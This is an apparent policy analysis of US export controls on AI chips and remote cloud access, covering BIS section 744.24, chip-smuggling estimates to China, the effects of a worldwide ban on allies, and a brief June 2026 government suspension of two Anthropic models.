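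The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This would help companies that already suspect misuse and worry about the legal risk of reporting it, but it would do little about those that prefer not to check for it.

### Section 744.24, step by step

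BIS acted before Congress did, but without declaring rental an export. The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the regulations, which requires a licence to move a chip when the chip will serve a data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Suppose a server maker in Taiwan wants to ship 1,000 H100s to a Japanese-owned data centre in Osaka. The operator plans to rent 800 to Tencent and the rest to Japanese firms. Using Morrison Foerster's account of the section, the test runs as follows:

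1. **The goods.** The section covers chips in 3A090 other than high-bandwidth memory, computers in 4A090, similar products that BIS classifies elsewhere, and the associated software and technology. The H100 is in 3A090.
2. **The movement.** There has to be an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Shipping the servers from Taiwan to Japan is a reexport.
3. **The customer.** The data centre must serve companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, Russia or Iran. Tencent qualifies, and so would its subsidiary in Tokyo.
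4. **The amount.** The computing power for such customers must exceed 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100s. Tencent's share comes to 800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600.
5. **The supplier's knowledge.** At the time of the transaction, the supplier must know what the data centre will do, which includes being aware of a high probability.

The server maker therefore needs a licence, even though Japan is an ally and the same shipment would need none if all the customers were Japanese. If Tencent took only 750 of the chips, their total TPP would be 11,874,000 and the section would not apply. The two earlier deals were much larger. At the B200's TPP of about 36,000, INF Tech's 2,300 chips come to nearly seven times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 chips come to 45 times the threshold.

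The operator could not avoid the threshold just by renting 400 chips in Osaka and 400 in Kobe to Tencent. BIS adds linked data centres together if they share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the machines that serve these customers from the rest.

The section also covers later changes in who uses the chips. If the operator first rents all 1,000 chips to a Japanese carmaker and then switches 800 of them to Tencent in 2028, BIS would treat the switch as an in-country transfer to a prohibited use, and the operator would need a licence even though no server leaves the building. The section therefore comes close to controlling the rental itself.

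The section excludes commercial recommender systems. Shipments in transit on 19 November can still be completed under certain conditions. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, gives the deadline as 21 December.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS probably chose this unusual wording, rather than calling continued service a violation, because a data centre that bought its chips lawfully and has changed nothing since is not exporting anything. BIS can still make it hard for the operator to buy more chips.

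### What the section leaves out

AIAIAI.FYI describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. The law firms' accounts don't support that, and Wiley's guide concludes that BIS narrowed its old position but did not entirely overturn it. The clearest evidence comes from rentals inside the United States. If Tencent rents 10,000 B300s in Texas, section 744.24 does not apply, because no chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

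The threshold also measures how much computing power a customer has at one time and ignores how long it keeps it. A Chinese developer with 750 H100s running at half their dense 16-bit peak could do the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that DeepSeek-R1 took in about 125 days:

**4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (750 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.5) ≈ 10.8 million seconds**

It could also rent 700 from each of five unrelated companies. Each would see only its own share and have no reason to think the threshold was near. The developer would lose some efficiency by working across five sites, though the experiments with DiLoCo suggest the loss may be tolerable. A limit on a customer's total computing in a year would be harder to get around, but someone would have to collect the figures from every provider.

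### BIS's reasons and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wanted to bring protection against remote access closer to the controls on chip shipments. It argues that a control on sales to China means little if Chinese companies can train the same models in Malaysia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence" by data centres and chip exporters, who must check whether anyone in the countries of concern directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

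Identifying who is behind each customer is a heavy demand on a small operator. A customer can truthfully name a holding company in Singapore, and the operator then has to find out who owns or controls it. Large cloud companies already have staff for this work. A small operator may decide it is cheaper to turn away any customer with a Chinese connection, including many that the section doesn't cover.

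Morrison Foerster instead criticizes the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers, calling them "significant but contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion have good reason to object if BIS now suggests that what they did was already unlawful.

Unusually, Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and BIS issued it without asking for comments first. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This process has little bearing on whether the policy is right, but it may help explain why operators still have basic questions about how to add up linked data centres.

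The broadest objection is that Chinese developers who lose rented American chips will turn to Chinese ones sooner. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from 2 December, tries to put numbers on this. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, at home or abroad, and models two policies:

| Policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production disappoints | 2030, if it succeeds |
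|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement leaves a larger American lead in either case, but the advantage is much smaller if Chinese factories do well. The table can't show how much of that advantage comes from stopping rentals, because Rhodium Group's strict policy also ends chip smuggling and H200 sales to China. The estimates also depend on effective enforcement, and Rhodium thinks a muddled policy somewhere between the two is more likely.

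### The first three weeks

Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters story of 12 November, based on three unnamed people. Reuters reported that some Chinese companies had contacted data-centre operators abroad to reserve capacity because they feared that a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would help the Remote Access Security Act pass Congress. BIS released its rule four days after the story.

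According to press reports collected by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has since told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries that now need licences. Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Some operators that had signed up Chinese customers now want to get rid of their Nvidia hardware, and lenders have frozen financing for such projects. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis is tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

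It is too early to attribute all of this to section 744.24, because the same rule introduced the licence requirement for those four countries, which stops shipments to local companies, even those without Chinese customers. Problems in Japan or South Korea, where only section 744.24 applies, would be better evidence of the section's own effect.

SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China itself. That is enough power to run nearly 1.2 million GPUs in H100 servers, not counting cooling. Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China, and servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of AI machines. SemiAnalysis puts the 2026 value visible in public trade data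 at about $11 billion or more. Some of the gap between the Chinese and Taiwanese figures has legitimate causes, since China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it first sends them, and the category includes ordinary servers. The prices are harder to explain without smuggling. The estimate covers chips that physically reached China, so rented chips would add to it. If renting becomes harder, smuggling will become more attractive to the same customers.

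### Three versions of a worldwide ban

A worldwide ban could treat cloud computing in at least three ways. The table shows what each would mean for a French laboratory that wants to use 1,000 B200s.

| What the laboratory wants to do | Hardware only | Hardware and foreign data centres | All foreign remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import new chips to Lyon | No | No | No |
| Rent chips already in Frankfurt | Yes | No | No |
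| Rent chips in Virginia | Yes | Yes | No |

A ban that covers only hardware would mainly hurt foreign companies that want to own their chips, especially cloud companies such as the Japanese operator in Osaka. Developers would lose much less, because they could still rent chips in America. A 10-gigabit line can carry a training text of 15 trillion tokens, about 60 terabytes, from Lyon to Virginia in about 13 hours. A finished model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would come back in nine minutes, and BIS no longer controls the export of model weights. But some customers, such as hospitals with patient records, may not be able to send their data to America.

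A hardware-only ban would require officials only to monitor shipments, and the 2018 Act already gives BIS the authority. But it would do little to stop dangerous AI, because foreign training would move to American data centres. American cloud companies would benefit most. Tencent could also rent computing power in Virginia on the same terms as a French laboratory, unless BIS extended its controls to data centres in the United States. The argument for the ban is stronger if the main concern is hostile governments, because the chips would at least be where American officials could inspect them and order them switched off.

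Extending the hardware ban to computing power rented from foreign data centres would matter for chips already abroad, since new ones could not be shipped there anyway. A small company in Lyon that rents from a site in Frankfurt would lose its supplier, and the site would lose most of its business. Regulators would need to know who was using every large data centre outside the United States. Customs records would not show this, so regulators would depend on the operators and on foreign governments, many of which would be angry about the ban.

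BIS could extend section 744.24 by removing the words that limit it to customers from D:5 countries and Macau. That would cover chips that are transferred or put to a new use after the ban. It would not clearly cover a data centre in Frankfurt that bought its chips in 2025 and keeps renting them to the same customers. BIS now deals with such sites by threatening to cut off their future supply of chips, but a ban with no exceptions would already end that supply. BIS would have to rely on blacklisting, which could still cut an operator off from American software and other equipment.

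If the ban covered all foreign remote access, every customer outside the United States would lose access to controlled accelerators, even those in Virginia data centers. American cloud companies would lose their foreign AI customers and could rent those chips to Americans instead, probably at lower prices. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies would need special treatment. Otherwise, an American carmaker could not let its own engineers in Munich use its machines.

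Providers would have to monitor customers continuously, because a rented chip can have a new user every hour, whereas a server passes through a port once. A foreign customer can also hide behind an American reseller or a private network that disguises its location. Such a ban would require at least the identity checks that Commerce proposed in 2024. Drafters could spare providers some work by setting a threshold, perhaps the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues use for clusters, so that they didn't have to investigate a student renting one chip for an afternoon. Providers would then have to watch for customers who split a large job among many accounts.

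The legal authority to ban renting computing power to foreign customers is doubtful. BIS could withdraw its old opinions, which are only its own interpretations, but the 2018 Act still defines an export as sending an item out of the country. The Act also lets BIS control some help that Americans give to foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence, but that would not cover a customer such as a film studio in Paris. The Remote Access Security Act would provide some of the missing authority, but as Introl describes it, the bill covers only certain forms of remote access, so it might not support a ban on ordinary customers in allied countries. A president could try emergency economic powers, as Commerce did with its 2024 proposal on checking customers' identities. Cutting off every foreign customer would be a far larger use of those powers, and cloud companies would sue. It would be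 better for Congress to grant the authority explicitly.

### What S. 4214 would cover

Section 4 of S. 4214 covers only physical hardware. It would not apply to a laboratory in Lyon that rents accelerators in Virginia, because the laboratory receives no hardware. The section applies to "any person" in a country without comparable laws, but only when someone exports or transfers hardware to that person.

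The ban extends to chips already abroad because it covers in-country transfers. If the owner of a weather-forecasting cluster in Lyon started using it to train language models at scale, the ban would apply because the end use had changed. A data centre in Lyon that already rented out its chips for AI could probably continue. BIS's old opinions treat a cloud company as selling a service, not transferring the machine, which suggests that a new customer is not a new end user of the chips, though someone could argue the opposite.

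Whether renting computing power counts as an export matters less if Congress passes the whole bill. Section 3 would halt the construction of AI data centres in the United States, so foreign demand could not lead to new ones there, and foreign and American developers would compete for roughly the same machines. If Congress passed only section 4, American cloud companies would have a strong incentive to build more data centres to serve foreign customers.

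Congress could add remote access to the acts that section 4 prohibits. It would then have to decide what happens to existing customers, because the section takes effect on the day the bill becomes law and could make a French company's training run illegal while it is still in progress.

### Renting chips and using a finished model

A customer who rents accelerators chooses which program runs on them, can train a model and can keep the trained weights. A chatbot user only sends questions and gets answers, while the provider decides which model runs, can refuse requests and keeps the weights. The law firm Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* divides access to AI into hardware, remote access to computing power, and the resulting products, such as a model's weights. A person in Lyon who asks a chatbot for a recipe has none of these in any useful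 sense, even though chips in Virginia compute the answer.

A ban on "all foreign remote access" could accidentally cover chatbots if its drafters did not define "remote access". BIS's old position on hosted software suggests a workable test: whether the customer can load its own program or download the model. Under that test, the ban would cover rented servers but not chatbots. It would also exclude a service that adjusts a model to a customer's examples but keeps the parameters on the provider's machines, even though the customer is paying for a small amount of training.

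Section 744.24 also leaves some doubt here. It applies to computing power supplied "to or for" Chinese companies, in Morrison Foerster's words. If an Australian company runs its own model on 1,000 H100s and a single Chinese customer sends most of the questions, one could argue that the company is supplying computing power "for" that customer.

The government has other ways to restrict finished models. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two of them. Whether a chip ban should also restrict them depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. A hostile government could use a finished model to plan a cyberattack without renting a chip. If the danger is a foreign laboratory building superintelligence, chatbots matter less but still pose some risk. Rhodium notes that leading developers have long used AI to write code and improve how their chips run. A laboratory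 in Lyon could use an American model for the same work, though it would still need thousands of accelerators to train its own model.

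## What exempting allies, or refusing to, would change

Exempting allies would leave open some of the routes by which chips reach China. Exempting no one would close many of them, but would also cut off allies whose factories, machines and inspectors the United States needs.

### How many chips reach China

The most detailed public estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

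Epoch reached this figure by combining two methods. One estimates how many chips left lawful supply chains. Epoch added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and reporters catch about a quarter of all smuggling. That assumption matters most, since Epoch considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible, which changes the total by a factor of eight.

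The other method starts with the black market in China. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added roughly a fifth for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

Two earlier estimates give similar results. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made one for 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025.

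| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from the black market | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
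| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is limited evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch used the CNAS method for its black-market estimate. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

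Epoch's diversion cases are more independent, but two of them account for nearly 90 per cent of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026) says this would be the largest export-control case in US history. The indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth reached China, so Epoch counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion. The other case involves Megaspeed, a company in Singapore.

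The shipments that researchers can document are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that uses public records to investigate illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. At that price per chip, the 50 shipments would have held about 440 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the records named. National trade figures suggest a much larger flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

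It therefore seems likely that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled, though the total could easily be half or double Epoch's middle figure. The routes in these sources run through South-East Asia and India, not France or Japan. Of the countries named, only India can still buy without a licence under the present country rules. This evidence supports watching particular countries more than it supports cutting off every ally, although smugglers may move to wherever the rules are loosest.

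A worldwide ban would also stop many more lawful sales than smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That leaves 18 per cent for everyone else, about six times the share that smugglers took to China.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, runs data centres in South-East Asia. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so GPUs are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. They might be in storage or at a site Nvidia did not count, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none went to China.

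The US government confirmed its investigation on 16 November 2026, in a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice departments. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) gives the sequence:

- In 2024 Commerce began looking into possible export violations.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents inspected the company in Singapore and interviewed one of its executives.
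- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", without saying that any had. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China.

Supporters of a ban can point out that a company barely two years old bought billions of dollars' worth of chips in Singapore before American agents visited it. Supporters of exemptions can reply that the agents could visit because Singapore is friendly. Local governments also have powers that Washington lacks. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that both countries are expanding their own investigations, and that a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers. Under a ban with no exemption, Singapore would be policing chips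 that its own companies could no longer buy.

### How much computing power allies have

Most allies would have little to fall back on. A group of investors, AI researchers and think-tank staff set out the problem for one continent in *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario in which dependence on foreign AI leaves Europe poor and powerless. The numbers behind it are in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures computing power by the electricity that AI data centres can draw:

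| Region | Share now | Share in 2031 on present policies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 80% | About 70% |
| China | About 11% | About 15% |
| Europe | About 5% | Just under 5% |
| Everyone else | About 4% | About 10% |

Measuring by electricity overstates China's capacity, because its chips do less work per watt, but it barely affects the comparison between Europe and America, which use the same hardware. EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) puts the European Union's AI chip capacity at 7 per cent of the American level. If the United States has 72 per cent of the world's total, the EU has about 5 per cent, which is consistent with the figure for Europe above. The tracker puts the EU's data-centre capacity of all kinds at 31 per cent of the American level, so Europe is much further behind America in AI chips than in data centres.

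The figure for 2031 is less certain. It comes from adding up existing and announced data centres, which gives 2.3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and just over 17 in 2031, and dividing by a projected world total of 373. It assumes that companies will finish most of the announced projects and that American chips will keep arriving. Suppose instead that a ban started at the end of 2026, that none of Europe's chips wore out and that the chips meant for Europe went elsewhere:

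**2.3 ÷ 373 = 0.6 per cent**

Europe's share would fall by seven-eighths. South Korea and Canada, with announced projects of about 4 gigawatts each, would lose most of their planned growth too.

American companies already own some of this capacity. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between hosting an activity and being home to the company behind it, and warns that neither alone gives a government control. A European government could tax or regulate an American data centre on its soil but might not be able to decide whose models run there.

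Critics of *Europe 2031* mostly object to its recommendations, which include hosting 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power in Europe by 2031. Frederike calculates in a newsletter that this would take 55 gigawatts and use more electricity than all of Germany did in 2024. Most of that capacity would run American models on American companies' hardware. Frederike also doubts that the best models will stay far enough ahead to justify the cost, since rivals now catch up in three to four months on average, by Epoch's measure. In *Europe 2031: A Response*, Weiler argues that the story hides its assumptions, especially the assumption that more data centres would protect Europe while the leading AI companies remain American. A defender replied in the comments that the story was meant as a warning rather than a detailed analysis.

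The critics cast little doubt on the present 5 per cent. They dispute how much the shortage matters. If slightly older models are good enough for most work, a European economy with few new chips would suffer less than the scenario suggests. But even older models need accelerators to run on, and a ban would stop Europe from adding any.

### What allies could withhold

American chip companies depend especially on suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan's TSMC supplies the advanced wafers and packaging in the leading AI chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory.

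A Taiwanese or Korean embargo would hurt within months, because Nvidia could not finish its accelerators. But it is unlikely, because TSMC and the Korean memory makers would lose some of their best customers, and Taiwan and South Korea both rely on the United States for their defence. A Dutch embargo would work more slowly, since the ASML machines already in TSMC's factories would keep running until they needed parts or servicing. ASML also relies on American components, including light sources built in California.

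Allies could more believably threaten to stop helping the United States against China than to embargo America, because they would lose money from an embargo but make money by selling more to China. Feith, a former National Security Council official, credits cooperation with the Netherlands since 2019 for keeping EUV machines out of China. But Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China other chipmaking tools, parts and servicing, and Feith says US controls can't fully work while they do.

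Washington could respond with the MATCH Act, a bill Feith supports, which would press allies to align their controls on these tools and, if they refused, use US powers over foreign goods made with American technology. Those powers work best on companies that need American parts. Even then, American officials can do little to inspect factories and shipments in the Netherlands and Japan without the host government's help.

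In *Europe 2031*'s scenario for 2028, Washington presses the Netherlands to stop selling China even ASML's older machines, other EU members offer little support, and the Dutch give in. The paper recommends a small coalition in which the Netherlands, Germany and France would bargain alongside countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. Frederike objects that these countries would be competing with each other for the same scarce chips. That is a good objection under present law, but a no-exemption ban would weaken it. If none of these countries could buy American chips, they would have less to compete for and a shared grievance. Exempting some allies but not others would keep them divided.

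The United States would also need more help from these governments to enforce a ban than it needs to enforce the present rules. It already relies on foundries in Taiwan and South Korea to check what they are making. C4ADS thinks even the existing controls need sustained coordination between BIS and governments in the region. The administration has been building a group, Pax Silica, to secure chip supply chains against China, and its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and India. Under a no-exemption ban, the United States would be asking those members to help guard a supply of chips they could not buy.

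Governments may cooperate for reasons other than access to chips. A government convinced that superintelligence is dangerous might welcome a worldwide limit, especially if the United States accepted the same limit at home. Scher and colleagues rely on this motive in their draft agreement. If Washington imposed a ban alone while American laboratories kept developing AI, other governments would have much less reason to help.

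### How fast other suppliers could grow

Huawei is the obvious alternative, but it could not replace much soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Feith cites estimates from the Institute for Progress that compare all American production for the year with Huawei's, measured in Nvidia's B300:

**United States: 6.89 million B300-equivalents**

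**Huawei: 62,000 to 160,000**

Even the higher Huawei figure is only 2.3 per cent of the American one. Countries outside America and China have been receiving perhaps 12 to 18 per cent of the world's new AI computing power. (The lower figure assumes that China's share stayed at 10 per cent and uses an American share of 78 per cent for the first half of 2026, which yam News, a Taiwanese site, reports from Epoch's data.) If Huawei exported every chip it made, it could therefore replace between an eighth and a fifth of what those countries would lose.

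Epoch thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory. This gives South Korea unusual influence. Korean memory is under US controls, but if the ban angered Seoul and it stopped enforcing them, Huawei could escape the memory shortage that most limits its production, and China could make more of its own AI chips.

Allies could also try to make their own accelerators. To escape US jurisdiction, they would need factories free of American technology. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) points out that new manufacturing capacity of any kind takes years to build. Europe plans to spend heavily, but over a decade. For the first few years of a ban, most allies would be short of chips whatever they did.

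Allies could not easily escape a ban, which is some comfort to its supporters. The longer-term risk is that a guaranteed market of rich countries would attract investment that Huawei and others can't get now. A European start-up that designs accelerators, for example, would no longer have to compete with Nvidia or any other American company at home, though it would still need somewhere to make its chips.

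### What American companies would lose

On the same estimates, if 12 to 18 per cent of American production goes to countries other than China and the United States, a ban would stop exports of about 0.8 to 1.2 million B300-equivalents a year. At the price Megaspeed paid, about $34,000 per GPU including the equipment around it, the lost sales would be worth $28 billion to $42 billion a year. The true figure could be well outside this range, because prices vary and some of the chips go to American companies' own sites abroad.

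For now, chipmakers might recover most of the lost export revenue by selling to Americans. CNAS reported in May 2026 that chip production had become the main limit on how fast companies could build AI data centres, and that demand had exceeded many manufacturers' forecasts. If Nvidia could not ship a B300 to Norway, it could probably sell it in Texas. The larger loss would come once supply caught up with American demand, and by then foreign customers might have adapted to other chips.

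The losses would be many times larger if Congress passed all of S. 4214, because the halt on US construction would leave chipmakers with few places to sell.

### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the United States cut off access to two AI models, with no exemption for allies. Anthropic had just released one of them, Fable 5, to the public. The other, Mythos 5, was a related model with fewer safeguards. It was available only to selected organisations because its skill at finding software flaws could help attackers as well as defenders.

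At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, in any country. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

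The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the technique was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

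According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order rested on the 2018 export control law's power over emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm calls it unprecedented to use them for a licence requirement covering every foreigner in the world. It also says the order departs from BIS's earlier opinions on remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, an American company with staff in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

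The British government asked for an exemption from the Fable 5 ban and was told there was "zero chance" of getting one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The European Union negotiated with the White House over access to a private company's product.

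Americans got access back first. On 26 June a second letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access this way. Commerce ended the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter. In return, the company said it would give the government its most advanced models to test before release, and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate jailbreaks.

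### How Europe responded

The anger crossed party lines. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among politicians calling for European control over AI. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug infrastructure they control (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky proposed pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder.

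Some Americans also opposed the restrictions. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

Europe took its largest practical step before the order, so the order cannot have caused it. On 3 June the Commission proposed a package for chips, data centres, AI and open-source software, with a target of €422 billion in investment over ten years, but it had not settled where the money would come from. One part is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had watered it down under American pressure. Only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would have to meet its strong standard for European control.

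Some European researchers wanted heavy joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A contract would have offered little protection in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers.

In these accounts, allied governments asked for exemptions, opened talks and promised to invest, but did not threaten to withhold machines or chips. A supporter of a ban could conclude that allies will object but comply, while an opponent could argue that if 19 days without two models caused this much anger, a permanent ban on chips would do lasting damage. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that acting alone might give Washington more leverage in the short term while encouraging allies to depend on it less.

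The order doesn't safely support either conclusion, because it differed from a chip ban. It ended before any government could have built a data centre or changed its trade policy, and retaliating would have made little sense while talks were under way. American users lost access too for the first two weeks. The order also concerned an alleged flaw in one company's products, which everyone could expect the company to fix.

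A chip ban would also take longer to affect users than the loss of a model, but it would be harder to work around. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, a hospital in Leeds lost access that evening but could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's within days. Under a chip ban, the hospital would notice nothing at first, because the accelerators already in Britain would keep working. The shortage would grow over several years as demand rose and chips wore out, and no other supplier could make up the difference. The public reaction might therefore start more quietly than it did in June, while governments would have far more reason to retaliate and far more time to prepare.
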